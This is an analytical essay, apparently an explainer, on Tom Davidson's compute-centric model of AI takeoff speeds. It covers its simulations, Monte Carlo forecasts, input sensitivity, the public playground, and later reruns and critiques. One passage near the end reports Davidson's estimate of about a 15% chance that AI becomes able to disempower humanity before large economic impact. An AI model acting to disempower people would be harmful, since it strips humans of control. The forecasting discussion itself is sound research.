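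Until 2030, the largest training run grows quickly because developers give it a larger share of the world's compute. The simulation then holds this share constant until investors wake up, which happens when AI can automate 6% of tasks. AI starts to automate tasks when the largest run passes 1e30 effective FLOP, and the run must then grow by about 0.7 orders of magnitude to reach the 6% threshold. Better chips and software add about 50% a year at this stage, so they would take three years to produce this growth on their own. Rising world spending on compute shortens this time.

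The largest run has to grow by another 1.3 OOMs to get from wake-up to 20% of tasks. In Davidson's toy calculation, it grows by about 0.7 OOMs a year just after wake-up. At that rate, this takes roughly two years, which puts wake-up around 2037 and the start of takeoff in 2039. Most of the acceleration in these two years comes from investors' money, because AI that does a tenth of the tasks raises research output by less than 40%.

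During takeoff, effective compute grows by 4 OOMs in five years, or about 0.8 a year. From 2022 to 2039 it grows by about 7.5 OOMs, or 0.44 a year. The pace also rises within takeoff. In the toy calculation that uses the minimum boost, getting from 20% to 50% of tasks takes a little over three of the five years. Getting from 50% to 100% takes less than two, even though it requires a larger increase in compute.

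The critic who tested the parallelisation penalty got 2040 rather than 2044 from the playground's best-guess scenario. Trading training compute for running compute has a five-year effect, which may explain the difference.

Effective compute has actually grown much faster than it does in the early years of this run. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* used 12-fold yearly growth, or nearly 1.1 OOMs a year, which is faster than the best-guess run's average during takeoff, when AI is already doing much of the research. At that rate, developers would cross a 4-OOM gap in under four years without any acceleration. Some of the growth comes from rapidly rising spending, which cannot continue indefinitely. In the updated model, the central scenario reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028, and the conservative one in 2035.

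### From 8 years to 12 and then to 5

Davidson reached his five-year figure in stages.

| Calculation | Length of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Toy calculation, human investment only | about 8 years |
| Full simulation, human investment only | about 12 years |
| Full simulation with AI doing part of the work | about 5 years |

He attributes the rise from 8 years to 12 to bottlenecks and complications that the toy calculation ignored. The parallelisation penalty and the slow replacement of old chips both delay the benefits of new spending. The timing of investment probably matters too. In the toy calculation, developers cross 1 of the 4 OOMs by giving the largest run a bigger share of the world's chips. In the simulation, investors start spending heavily before AI reaches 20% of tasks, so developers have already made part of that increase when takeoff starts. If they had made all of it, the toy estimate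 would be 4 ÷ 0.4, or 10 years.

The 12-year figure is uncertain. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the same scenario without AI's help takes 14.0 years for tasks in the general economy and 12.5 years for tasks in research. The summary's figure may come from the research result or from an earlier version.

Adding AI's help shortens takeoff in the general economy to 5.0 years. This changes the result more than all the extra detail about human investment does, so the five-year figure depends heavily on the automation formulas.

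### Why the dates are earlier than in Bio Anchors

Davidson compares the simulation's dates with those of Bio Anchors for three training requirements. He assumes a wider gap between partial and full automation when AGI is harder to train.

| FLOP to train AGI | Gap, in OOMs | Bio Anchors: transformative AI | Simulation: full automation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e33 | 3 | 2043 | 2038 | 5 years |
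| 1e36 | 4 | 2050 | 2044 | 6 years |
| 1e39 | 6 | 2062 | 2050 | 12 years |

His own table gives 8 years as the difference in the last row, which does not match its dates.

He estimates that work done by AI short of AGI, which Bio Anchors leaves out, is the largest cause and accounts for about six years.

Faster growth in spending accounts for about two more years. In Bio Anchors, this growth slows sharply once a training run costs about $200 billion. In the simulation, developers use about 10% of the world's compute for the largest run within a few years of wake-up, and world spending on compute keeps doubling about every three years.

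These two effects add up to eight years, but the dates in the middle row are only six years apart because other parts of the simulation offset two of those years. One of those parts is probably chip progress, which is slower before wake-up than in Bio Anchors.

The simulation's dates are also less sensitive than those in Bio Anchors to how hard AGI is to train. Raising the requirement from 1e33 to 1e39 FLOP delays transformative AI by 19 years in Bio Anchors, but it delays full automation by only 12 years in the simulation. In the simulation's 1e39 case, AI can already do 20% of tasks at 1e33 FLOP, so it helps developers with the last six orders of magnitude. If the gap between 20% and full automation were only three orders of magnitude, AI would start helping much later and AGI would arrive later too. For any fixed AGI requirement, a wider gap tends to mean a longer takeoff but an earlier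 AGI.

The table understates how much earlier Davidson's dates are, because Bio Anchors forecasts transformative AI while the simulation forecasts full automation, which he considers harder. At the growth rates in Bio Anchors, meeting the extra factor of ten in his training requirement for AGI would take three or four years, which would widen the difference in the middle row to nine or ten years. This is consistent with the runs with varied inputs, where the median date for AGI is 2043, compared with 2053 in Bio Anchors.

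## The forecasts and the claims drawn from them

The best-guess run, which produces a five-year takeoff and full automation in 2044, uses one value for each input, and several of those values are guesses. To find out how much the guesses matter, Davidson and Epoch ran the simulation 10,000 times with different inputs, a method called Monte Carlo analysis.

### How each run gets its inputs

For almost every input, Davidson chose a best guess, a "conservative" value that makes takeoff slower and an "aggressive" value that makes it faster. Half of the draws fall between the conservative value and the best guess, and the other half between the best guess and the aggressive value. Within each half, the draws are uniform on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 1 and 2 is as likely as one between 2 and 4. The returns to software research, r, range from 0.8 to 5 around a best guess of 1.25. On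 a logarithmic scale, 2.5 is midway between 1.25 and 5, so about a quarter of the initial draws exceed 2.5, the value Kokotajlo prefers.

The AGI training requirement comes from the Bio Anchors distribution, which Davidson moved up by one order of magnitude (OOM). He also lowered from 10% to 4% the probability that AGI takes more compute than evolution used.

Some inputs tend to move together. The most important correlations are:

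- **Investment in different areas (strong).** If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too.
- **AGI requirement and gap (medium).** AGI might need an especially expensive kind of training that AI could do without for a fifth of tasks. A high requirement therefore tends to come with a wide gap.
- **AGI requirement and investment (medium).** If AGI is easier to train, spending starts from a lower base and can grow faster.

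Davidson thinks he made the correlations too strong, which would produce too many extreme results. But every input except the AGI requirement must stay within the range he gave it, which makes extreme results too rare.

The program rejected any draw of inputs implying that existing AI could readily automate more than 1% of the economy or more than 5% of research and development, because that contradicted what people could already see. It then redrew every input except the AGI requirement. Cotra had already adjusted her distribution for that requirement because transformative AI did not seem close, so redrawing it would have counted the same evidence twice.

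This mostly eliminates wide gaps in runs where AGI is easy to train. If training AGI takes 1e30 FLOP, for example, a gap of 4 OOMs would mean that AI could already do about 4% of tasks in 2022, so the program rejects it. The gap must be below about 3.7 OOMs to pass the 1% test. If training AGI takes 1e36 FLOP, any gap up to about 7.8 OOMs passes.

The rejections reduce the median gap from 4 orders of magnitude (OOMs) to 3.3. In the best-guess run, effective compute grows by an average of 0.8 OOMs a year during takeoff, so crossing the smaller gap takes about four years instead of five. Allowing for the possibility that AI research is much easier to automate than other work shortens the median to about three years.

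The size of the first reduction depends on the requirements for AI that can do only a few tasks, which are the least certain part of the schedule. If the code had spaced these requirements as widely as Davidson expected, the program would have rejected more wide gaps, and the median takeoff would probably have been even shorter.

### What the runs predict

Davidson also repeated the analysis with a distribution of AGI requirements centred on 1e31 FLOP, because his median of 1e36 is higher than some other people's.

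| Percentile | Takeoff in years, median requirement 1e36 | Year of full automation | Takeoff in years, median requirement 1e31 | Year of full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3 | 2025.7 | 0.2 | 2024.8 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 2029.6 | 0.5 | 2027 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 2032.7 | 0.7 | 2028.6 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 2043.3 | 1.7 | 2033.7 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 2070.3 | 3.9 | 2044.1 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 2100 or later | 6.1 | 2054.9 |
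| 99% | 28 | 2100 or later | 20 | 2100 or later |

Each column ranks the runs separately, so a row does not describe any one future. The takeoff times also leave out runs in which AI still cannot automate everything by 2100. *Monte Carlo analysis*, a results page on the playground's website, puts the chance of full automation before 2100 at 89%. The missing 11% are probably mostly runs in which AGI is very hard to train, and these tend to have slow takeoffs, so the full range of possible takeoffs extends further than the table suggests. (Another version of the model gives medians of 2045 and 3.6 years.)

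About 15% of the runs in the main analysis have a takeoff of less than a year, and about 15% have one of more than ten years. Most of the very short takeoffs combine a small gap with plenty of room to increase the share of the world's chips used in the largest training run. Some also start with AI already doing much of the research. Takeoff is faster when AGI is easier to train, because a low training requirement limits the gap and developers have more room left to increase that share when AI can first do 20% of tasks.

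However, *Monte Carlo analysis* gives a 74% chance that takeoff is slow by Christiano's definition, meaning that world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. A three-year takeoff can meet this definition because AI starts to raise output before it can do 20% of tasks.

Davidson also reports how fast things are changing at various times before full automation. These are the median doubling times, in years:

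| Quantity | 10 years before | 5 years before | 2 years before | 1 year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.2 | 0.3 |
| Software | 2.9 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| World output | 21.1 | 8.4 | 2.4 | 0.7 |

Most of the acceleration happens in the last two years. The rate of software progress changes little between ten and five years before the end, but one year before the end, software doubles about every ten weeks. Davidson thinks world output grows too fast in the simulation because firms there deploy AI immediately.

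### Davidson's own probabilities

Davidson adjusted these results by eye for things the model leaves out and described his probabilities as "still massively in flux". The table compares takeoff times from the simulation with his own estimates, in years. "Research" means tasks in software and hardware research.

| Percentile | Simulation, whole economy | Davidson, whole economy | Simulation, research | Davidson, research |
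|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

Takeoff takes longer when measured by research tasks because the starting point comes earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may already have automated most AI research, so progress is fast. Progress is slower when AI can do only 20% of research tasks, because most of that research is not yet automated.

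He made two opposing adjustments. He added about 10 percentage points to the probability that takeoff lasts less than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump and cross even a wide gap very quickly. He thinks there is about a 6% chance that, somewhere around the human range, AI makes a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at earlier rates. He also made takeoff about 30% longer in general, because laboratories need time to start using AI in their own research, people need time to move to new tasks, and developers have to do tedious work, such as gathering data, that the model ignores.

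The two adjustments mainly widen the range and roughly cancel at the median. Adding 30% to 2.9 years gives 3.8, and the extra probability of a very fast takeoff brings this back to about 3. Even the 20-year figure allows only for ordinary testing and gradual release, not for governments or companies deliberately delaying AI because they think it is dangerous.

### Which inputs matter most

To find out which guesses affect takeoff speed most, Davidson and Epoch moved each input from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. Davidson drew up this ranking from the results:

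1. the training requirement for AGI
2. the effective FLOP gap
3. the parallelisation penalty in research
4. the returns to software research
5. how much easier AI research is to automate than the rest of the economy
6. how strongly tasks that AI cannot do hold back research
7. how far longer thinking can make up for a smaller training run

An input's place on this list depends on both how strongly it affects the model's output and how wide a range Davidson gave it. Better evidence about the compute needed for AGI would narrow that input's range and move it down the list, even if the model stayed the same.

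Epoch AI calls this analysis "superficial". Its main weakness is that it changes one input at a time, so it cannot reveal how each input's effect depends on the values of all the others. A stronger parallelisation penalty, for example, delayed full automation by five years in the best-guess scenario but by only two in the aggressive one.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* suggests several better tests. One averages an input's effect over many settings of the others, and another measures the effect of changing each pair of inputs together. The reviewer also wanted to know how closely each input correlates with takeoff speed across all the Monte Carlo runs, where related inputs vary together as they might in reality. Finally, the reviewer wanted warnings wherever the playground calls a setting "aggressive", because a narrow gap shortens takeoff but delays AGI.

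This kind of analysis cannot test the model's equations. For instance, all 10,000 runs use the same rule for spreading training requirements across tasks, so they don't show how much the forecast would change under another rule.

### Does a slower takeoff bring AGI sooner?

In January 2023, Davidson published a shorter essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, with conclusions he thought applied even for people who reject his framework. One is that, for a given difficulty of AGI, a slower takeoff means AGI arrives earlier.

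In the simulation, a wider gap lets AI start speeding up research and attracting investment earlier, which brings full automation forward. When Davidson experimented with the model, shortening takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

This is also why he became more confident that AGI will arrive by 2060. For AGI to take longer, he thinks, it would probably have to be very hard to train, and the gap between it and weaker AI would have to be narrow. Otherwise weaker AI would arrive well before 2060 and help developers build AGI. He grants that this is a little too simple, because research might yield so little that developers do not reach even weaker AI in time.

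The critic who had rewritten the schedule of training requirements accepted the claim as a statement about the model but not about the world. Changing only the gap assumes that whatever makes takeoff slow has no other effect on progress. If takeoff is slow because harder tasks are difficult to hand over to AI in practice, the same difficulties might make it harder for plentiful AI work on some research tasks to make up for scarce human work on others. They might also make AI too expensive for firms to let it think for long.

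The critic modeled this possibility by changing three of the best-guess inputs. The gap rises from 1e4 to 1e7, ρ in research falls from −0.5 to −1.25, and developers can no longer use longer thinking to make up for a smaller training run. The AGI requirement stays at 1e36 FLOP, but takeoff is slower and AGI arrives later.

The new ρ greatly reduces the effect of partial automation. When AI has taken over half of the research tasks, it can multiply output by at most 3.5, compared with 8 in the best-guess run. Removing the option of longer thinking also matters, because that option makes a difference of about five years in the best-guess run. This is the least convincing of the three changes, because developers now use longer thinking routinely. The counterexample would be stronger if it worked without this change.

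Still, the critic is right that the claim depends on why takeoff is slow. It holds if takeoff is slow because AI masters some tasks much earlier than others, which is Davidson's main reason for expecting a wide gap, but it can fail if whatever slows takeoff also makes AI less useful for research.

### Can takeoff last more than ten years?

In his essay, Davidson also concludes that takeoff won't last more than ten years unless AGI is very hard to develop. He argues that three things are difficult to believe together: that AI will have an enormous economic impact before AGI, that AGI does not take an extremely large training run, and that decades will pass between that impact and AGI. An enormous impact would bring in investment and speed up research, so training runs would grow quickly, and developers would reach AGI within about ten years unless it needed an extremely large run. In the playground,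 he found it hard to get a takeoff longer than ten years unless AGI took at least 1e38 FLOP.

But takeoff lasts 27 years in one of his own medium-timelines scenarios, which uses inputs that favour a slow takeoff. Slow research and investment can therefore stretch takeoff well past ten years without the assumptions of his long-timelines scenarios, though this does not refute a claim about what is likely.

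The critic objected that playing with the model can't rule out futures the model can't represent. For example, AI might automate the easy tasks and then run short of the high-quality data it needs to learn harder ones. Investors might then lose interest, and takeoff could last for decades even if AGI required fairly little compute. In the simulation, investment doesn't collapse after investors wake up, and data isn't an input. The critic also asked what the argument is based on. If it is based on the model's estimates, it can't also be a reason to trust the model, and if it is based on something else, Davidson needs to say what.

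Later measurements provide some independent support. Effective compute has been growing by nearly 1.1 OOMs a year. Part of that growth comes from rising spending on the largest run, which cannot continue for long, but the rate is nearly 0.7 OOMs a year even without it. Ten years at the lower rate would cover almost 7 OOMs, close to the top of the range Davidson considers plausible for the gap. If chips and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates, a takeoff of more than ten years would require a very wide gap, which is possible only if AGI is hard to train.

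This calculation does not address the critic's example, in which progress slows because data or money runs out. Davidson concedes that, unlike compute and algorithms, the supply of high-quality data was not already doubling every one to three years. He also mentions, as a historical reason for doubt, that computers took decades to go from beginner to champion in chess, Go and draughts. He suggests that those games may be a poor guide because most of the progress came from older, slower methods, with less investment and no help from AI. The range of skill among professional players is also much narrower than the full human range.

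His claim is therefore reasonable as a forecast of what happens if research and investment continue. It does not show that they will.

### From AGI to superintelligence

Davidson's best guess is that superintelligence, meaning AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, will arrive less than a year after AGI unless people deliberately slow down.

His main reason is the speed of software progress. He estimates that algorithms already double in efficiency about once a year through human effort alone. By the time developers have trained AGI, they will have enough compute to run so many copies that the thinking devoted to software research rises more than tenfold. The copies will also be superhuman at some things. He concludes that the first doubling of software efficiency after AGI will take a month or less.

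That estimate uses a faster starting rate than his simulation. For progress towards AGI, the simulation assumed that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years before investors recognise AI's potential, and a tenfold speedup would reduce this to three months. The faster starting rate has proved the better guess, because algorithms have been doubling in efficiency about every eight months.

What happens after the first doubling depends on r. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson and Daniel Eth argue that soon after AI can fully automate AI research, developers will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human ones, so progress will be much faster than today. Whether progress then keeps accelerating depends mainly on two opposing forces. Better AI does better research, but the remaining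 improvements get harder to find.

The equation for research progress introduced earlier shows how these forces balance. Suppose AI does all the research, the number of chips is fixed, and doubling the efficiency of software also doubles the amount of research AI can do. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as much research gets done each month. So:

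time for the next doubling = time for the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

Each doubling takes less time than the one before if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1. The table assumes the first doubling takes one month. The r values 0.4, 1.2 and 3.6 are the bottom, middle and top of Forethought's later estimate, and 0.8 is the conservative value in Davidson's simulation.

| r | Each doubling takes | Result |
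|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long as the last | 8-fold improvement in a year |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times as long | about 110-fold improvement in a year |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | runaway progress after about 9 months |
| 3.6 | 0.61 times as long | runaway progress after about 2.5 months |

Real software cannot improve without limit, so runaway progress would eventually stop. Davidson estimated that, after allowing for experiments, it would do so after 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of improvement.

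The table shows that his claim does not require acceleration. With r at 0.8, software improves by about 2 OOMs in a year even though progress slows. On the best-guess schedule, going from AI that can do half of all tasks to AI that can do all of them takes a slightly larger improvement. But if r is 0.4, software improves by less than 1 OOM in a year. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* likewise treats these returns as crucial to how fast AI develops, and proposes new ways to estimate them.

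The length of the first doubling also matters. If it takes three months instead of one, and r is 1.2, software improves only about 30-fold in the first year, and runaway progress is more than two years away.

Davidson lists several things that could slow progress. Software may have become much harder to improve by then, or researchers may have to wait for expensive experiments. If AGI turns out to need less than 1e28 FLOP, there may not be enough compute to run many copies of it. Long training runs could be especially hard to get around. If every important improvement required a new four-month run, developers could train only three generations of AI a year, however quickly AI came up with ideas. To go faster, they would need shorter runs or ways to improve a system without retraining it.

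He still expects superintelligence within a year, partly because chips will also improve quickly. AI less capable than AGI will already have spent years helping to design chips and increase factory output. In a later run of the simulation with updated inputs, software improves by 6 or 7 orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, and hardware by about 4.

I would not put much weight on the exact figure of one year.

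The claim that superintelligence would follow AGI quickly is better supported because it holds for most values of r in the table, as long as new training runs are not a severe bottleneck.

### December 2026 on the forecast

In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, the reviewer complained that nobody had validated the model and suggested starting it in 2012 to see how well it predicted the next ten years. The reviewer also suggested picking out surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027.

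It is too early to test the forecast dates well. AI could not readily automate all cognitive work by late 2025, which rules out only about the earliest 1% of the main runs. If it still cannot by the end of 2026, that would rule out nearly 10% of the runs with requirements centred on 1e31 FLOP.

The speeds of progress are more informative, but they match different stages of the forecast. By early 2025, software was doubling about every eight months, a rate the median forecast reaches only one to two years before full automation. FLOP per dollar was doubling every 1.5 to 2.3 years, as it does in the forecast two to five years before full automation. World output is still growing at roughly its old pace, as it does in the forecast ten years or more before full automation. The rapid software progress began while people were still doing nearly all the research, so it does not mean that full automation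 is a year away.

Under Davidson's best-guess schedule of training requirements, AI below 1e30 FLOP of effective compute cannot automate anything. By one rough estimate, the best systems of late 2024 had used about 1e27 FLOP, and growth of 12-fold a year would bring this to about 1.4e29 by the end of 2026, still below that threshold. But by the same estimate, the 2024 systems could already do about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research, and if that figure is even roughly right, the best-guess schedule is wrong.

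Two simple changes would make it fit. Treating 2.5% as the share for the whole economy, which is probably a little too high, gives these results:

| Change to the best guess | AGI requirement | Gap | Share of tasks AI could do at the end of 2026 | Distance left to AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is easier to train | 5e32 FLOP | 4 OOMs | about 28% | 3.6 OOMs |
| The gap is wider | 1e36 FLOP | 6.3 OOMs | about 16% | 6.8 OOMs |

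Both put December 2026 near the start of takeoff, more than ten years earlier than the best-guess run. If growth continued at its recent rate without accelerating, AGI would then be a little over three years away in one case and more than six in the other. These figures are rough because they depend on a guess about 2024 and on two further years of rapid growth.

AI revenues suggest a much earlier stage. On Davidson's scale, AI that can do 1% of cognitive tasks could add about $0.5 trillion a year to world output, and the combined revenue of companies that sell AI models is still well below that.

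But revenue measures what customers have bought, while "readily automate" describes what AI could do if organisations spent up to a year adapting their work to it, which most have not done. Competition can also keep the price of AI far below the value of the work it does. On the other hand, some revenue comes from uses that replace no work anyone was paid to do in 2020. Low revenue therefore does not show that AI can do less than 1% of tasks, though if the true figure were near 20%, firms would be forgoing an enormous amount of money.

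Tests based on paid work come closer to measuring ability. The Remote Labor Index, introduced in 2025, gives AI agents freelance projects that people had been paid to complete, and evaluators judge whether the results are at least as good as the human professional's. The score is still not a share of cognitive tasks, and it understates what AI could readily automate. An agent that does nine tenths of a project well and spoils the rest fails it, although a firm might automate the nine tenths. The test also doesn't allow a year for a firm to reorganise the work around the agents.

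Other features could make it too high. Freelance projects come with a clear brief and end in a product that someone can inspect, whereas much paid work involves colleagues, long-running responsibilities or unwritten knowledge. The projects are not weighted by what everyone earned in 2020, and the test does not measure whether there are enough chips to replace everyone who does such work.

AI revenue may also give little warning of danger. The simulation implies a delay between AI actually adding $10 trillion a year to the economy and AI being able to kill everyone if it wanted to. Davidson expects slow deployment to make that delay many years shorter, and he thinks the dangerous AI might even come first. In his essay, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while still adding less than $3 trillion a year to the economy.

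## The public playground and what its users found

Readers who doubted Davidson's inputs could replace them in a public simulation. His January 2023 essay, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, linked to a website where they could run it and described the underlying report as a draft. He presented the draft in March at an event hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI, according to GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. Scott Alexander reviewed it in June on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The web version of the summary is dated June 27, 2023, by which time people had been arguing about the draft for five months.

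One earlier user of the playground was the reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, who found the report confusing until trying it. The reviewer asked Davidson to link to the playground early and to present his conclusions as what the model produces from certain inputs. Davidson seems to have taken the advice. The June summary recommends trying the model before reading on, and the website describes its main results as following from Davidson's beliefs.

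### What Epoch built

The playground is a page of input fields next to graphs of the main variables and tables summarising the results. Alexander counted sixteen main inputs and fifty additional ones. Each of the three presets (conservative, best guess and aggressive) fills in all the fields at once.

Each field comes with a definition, a best guess and a justification. For example, "hardware adoption delay" is defined as the years between a chip's design and its commercial release. The best guess is 1 year. The conservative value is 2.5 years, roughly the time it takes to build a new chip factory, and the aggressive value is zero, for designs that existing production lines can make.

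One reader of Davidson's essay asked whether another field in the playground covered the time needed to make hundreds of thousands of the new chips and build a supercomputer from them. Davidson replied that none did, but that a new chip still takes months or years to become a significant part of the world's stock. The reader also suggested that a rush for better chips might require new factories for the machines that make chips. Davidson agreed that this could lengthen the delay and said longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

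Besides the playground, Epoch AI put four reports on the site: the main Monte Carlo analysis, a second one with lower training requirements, a ranking of inputs by importance, and a comparison of several scenarios. Another page sets out the equations with a diagram, and readers can click on any part of it to see how that part works.

The code is public too, although Epoch warns visitors that it is unfinished and advises them not to look at it yet. The instructions explain how to copy the spreadsheet of inputs, edit it and rerun any of the analyses. They also describe the conservative and aggressive values as the 5th and 95th percentiles of a distribution, but Davidson's summary treats them as hard limits. The two descriptions imply different Monte Carlo results, because percentiles would let one draw in ten fall outside the range.

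### Changing one input

The best-guess preset gives AI that can do 20% of tasks in 2036 and all of them in 2040, a takeoff of about four years. A user later updated the model, then lowered the training requirement for AGI from 1e36 to 2e32 FLOP, arguing that the AI of late 2024 could already do a little AI research. This moved full automation to 2032.

The requirement fell by 3.7 orders of magnitude (OOMs). In Davidson's best-guess run, effective compute grows by about 0.44 OOMs a year before takeoff, so 3.7 OOMs take a little over eight years. The change therefore mostly removes years of slow early growth. Although the field's name doesn't suggest it, leaving the gap at 10,000 means that the requirement for every smaller share of tasks also falls by the same factor of 5,000, including the share that prompts investors to increase their spending faster.

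The same user separately raised the growth rates of spending, chip research and software research to match recent trends, and then combined the two changes.

| Settings | AI can do 20% of tasks | AI can do all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 2036 | 2040 |
| Lower AGI requirement | not reported | 2032 |
| Faster growth | not reported | late 2034 |
| Both changes | 2026 | late 2028 |

The two changes save eight years and five or six years on their own, but only eleven or twelve together. When AGI needs less compute, less growth is needed to reach it, so faster growth saves less time.

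The dates that depend on faster growth may be too early because the user may have entered growth rates in the wrong units. The user wanted the cost of the largest training run to grow 2.5-fold a year and entered 1.5, meaning an increase of 150%. Davidson's report uses continuous compounding, under which 1.5 means growth by a factor of e^1.5, or about 4.5, a year. The correct entry would be 0.92. The playground's default for this field after wake-up is 1.1, which gives the tripling in Davidson's summary only if compounding is continuous. This suggests that the fields follow his convention, though the labels evidently didn't make that clear. The 2032 date doesn't depend on these entries.

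With a median requirement of 1e36 FLOP, Davidson gave in his essay about a 25% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and 50% that it lasts less than three years. With a median of 1e31 FLOP, those probabilities would be about 40% and 70%.

### Kokotajlo's settings

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had drafted most of the essay's explanation of the framework, encouraged everyone to spend ten minutes with the playground. He suggested that they go through the five or ten most important inputs, change any that seemed wrong, and leave the ones they had no opinion about. He also suggested that they try to make the model reproduce the future they already expected, to see how hard that was.

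His own run started from the best guess with three changes:

- an AGI requirement of 3e29 FLOP instead of 1e36
- returns to software research of 2.5 instead of 1.25
- a gap of 100 instead of 10,000

In this run, AI could automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028. These results were close to a story he had written in 2021 about the next five years, with a requirement of 3e29 in mind, and he tentatively adopted the run's numbers to accompany it.

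He marked the last two changes as optional, but the narrower gap is nearly essential. With a requirement of 3e29 FLOP and a gap of 10,000, the model implies that the largest training run of 2022 was already enough to automate nearly 9% of all tasks. Investors would have recognized AI's potential by then, and the Monte Carlo analysis would have rejected the combination. With a gap of 100, automation starts at 3e26 FLOP, a hundred times the compute of that run.

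The agreement between his inputs and his story isn't independent evidence for either, since he chose the inputs he had in mind when he wrote the story. But his 4% for 2024 fits the rough estimate mentioned earlier, that 2024 systems could automate about 2.5% of AI research, while the best-guess preset has AI automating nothing until well after 2024. This is modest evidence for his lower requirement.

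Another commenter thought most people in the field were closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Davidson's. The commenter guessed that the middle 70% of AI safety researchers would put the requirement between 1e29 and 1e33 FLOP. Davidson's median is far outside that range, and the commenter urged Open Philanthropy to find out why. No survey supported the guess. The website already included a second Monte Carlo analysis with a median within that range, 1e31 FLOP, which reaches full automation about ten years earlier than the main analysis.

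Kokotajlo replied that he had once gone through Cotra's Bio Anchors spreadsheet in the same way and found that the training requirement was their largest source of disagreement. He wanted to debate that number by asking whether 12 more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for AGI, and what anyone could build with that much.

An answer that holds under the default settings can fail under other users' settings. One reader worried that the first AGI might need $100 million of hardware to do the work of ten people, so little would change until chips became cheaper. Someone replied that, under the default settings, training an AGI takes about 13 orders of magnitude more compute than running one for a working year, so the compute needed to run it hardly matters. In Kokotajlo's scenario, where training takes 3e29 FLOP and running an AGI takes the same compute as before, the difference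 is between six and seven orders of magnitude. The computers that trained the AGI could then run about 3 million copies, which is plenty for AI research but far too few to replace the world's office workers. The worry therefore has much more force in Kokotajlo's scenario than in Davidson's.

### Alexander's attempt to remove the explosion

In his Astral Codex Ten review, Alexander used the playground to test whether the whole result depended on one number. He had in mind a critic's argument that Bio Anchors, despite its many inputs, depended almost entirely on continued progress in chips.

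He found that the dates were easy to change; making AGI harder to train, for example, delayed it. But the curves for hardware and especially software nearly always shot upwards around the time of AGI. He could prevent this by setting either the parallelisation penalty or a field called "labor substitution R&D" close to zero. With the parallelisation penalty that low, extra researchers added almost nothing. He thought both settings were hard to reconcile with what economists observe, though he allowed that a hundred million artificial researchers might run into obstacles nobody has seen before.

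Alexander took the substitution field to be ρ, the parameter for bottlenecks, and said that a value near zero means bottlenecks dominate completely. That is true of the elasticity of substitution, σ, but ρ has to be far below zero to have this effect. Either the field shows σ or Alexander misread what he had changed. A careful reader using the tool could not tell which, so Alexander's result for this input is weak evidence.

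He also couldn't explain why the conservative preset removed the explosion even after he put both of those inputs back to their normal values, since no other obvious input seemed responsible. The preset probably removes the explosion because it makes dozens of inputs unfavourable at once. Slightly lower returns, slower investment and a higher requirement might not change the curve's shape individually but might flatten it together. Alexander's finding that the explosion is robust therefore holds for changes to one or two inputs, but not for a world that is somewhat less favourable in every respect. Such a world is less likely than any one of the unfavourable conditions alone.

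Alexander also worried that the forecast date might just match the "vibes", or what people already believed. Forecasters tend to reconsider their inputs when a model's result seems crazy and stop when it seems sane, so the results of a model with many inputs can drift towards existing opinion. People around him expected human-level AI in the 2030s or early 2040s, and the model's median was 2043. He did not accuse Davidson of rigging it. He trusted the three-year takeoff more, because it sounded fairly crazy and there was no common opinion for it to match.

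He added that the date might be too late by the model's own logic. Davidson's model adds a source of acceleration to Bio Anchors, so it should predict an earlier date than Bio Anchors, but Cotra had since moved her own median to 2040, partly because she had read Davidson's work. The two forecasts don't contradict each other, because Davidson's runs still used Cotra's original training requirements, while her new date also reflected other changes of mind. Anyone who accepted her reasons for moving could have changed the playground's inputs to match, and would probably have got a date before 2040.

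The later update shows how hard it is to rule out the drift he described. It moved the forecast for full automation to around 2030 just as many people in AI had begun to expect AGI within a few years. About half of the shift came from measurements of growth in compute and algorithms, which those expectations would not have affected. The rest came from a judgement about how much AI research existing systems could do, which they could easily have influenced.

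### Why the published figures differ

Several versions of the headline results are in circulation, and people who quote them may not be describing the same run.

| Result | One version | Another version |
|---|---|---|
| Full automation, best-guess inputs | 2044 (Davidson's summary) | 2040 (playground) |
| Median date, Monte Carlo | 2043 (*Monte Carlo analysis* and the summary) | 2045 (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*) |
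| Median takeoff, Monte Carlo | 2.9 years (*Monte Carlo analysis* and the summary) | 3.6 years (*Description of the Full Takeoff Model*) |

The most likely cause of the difference between 2044 and 2040 is the option of longer thinking, which Davidson estimates makes the date about five years earlier. This would roughly account for the difference if the 2044 run leaves the option out, as the draft did, and the playground's preset includes it. Alexander's review gives 2034 as the year investors wake up, which fits a run in which AI can do 20% of tasks in 2036, so the playground had probably moved to the earlier dates by June 2023.

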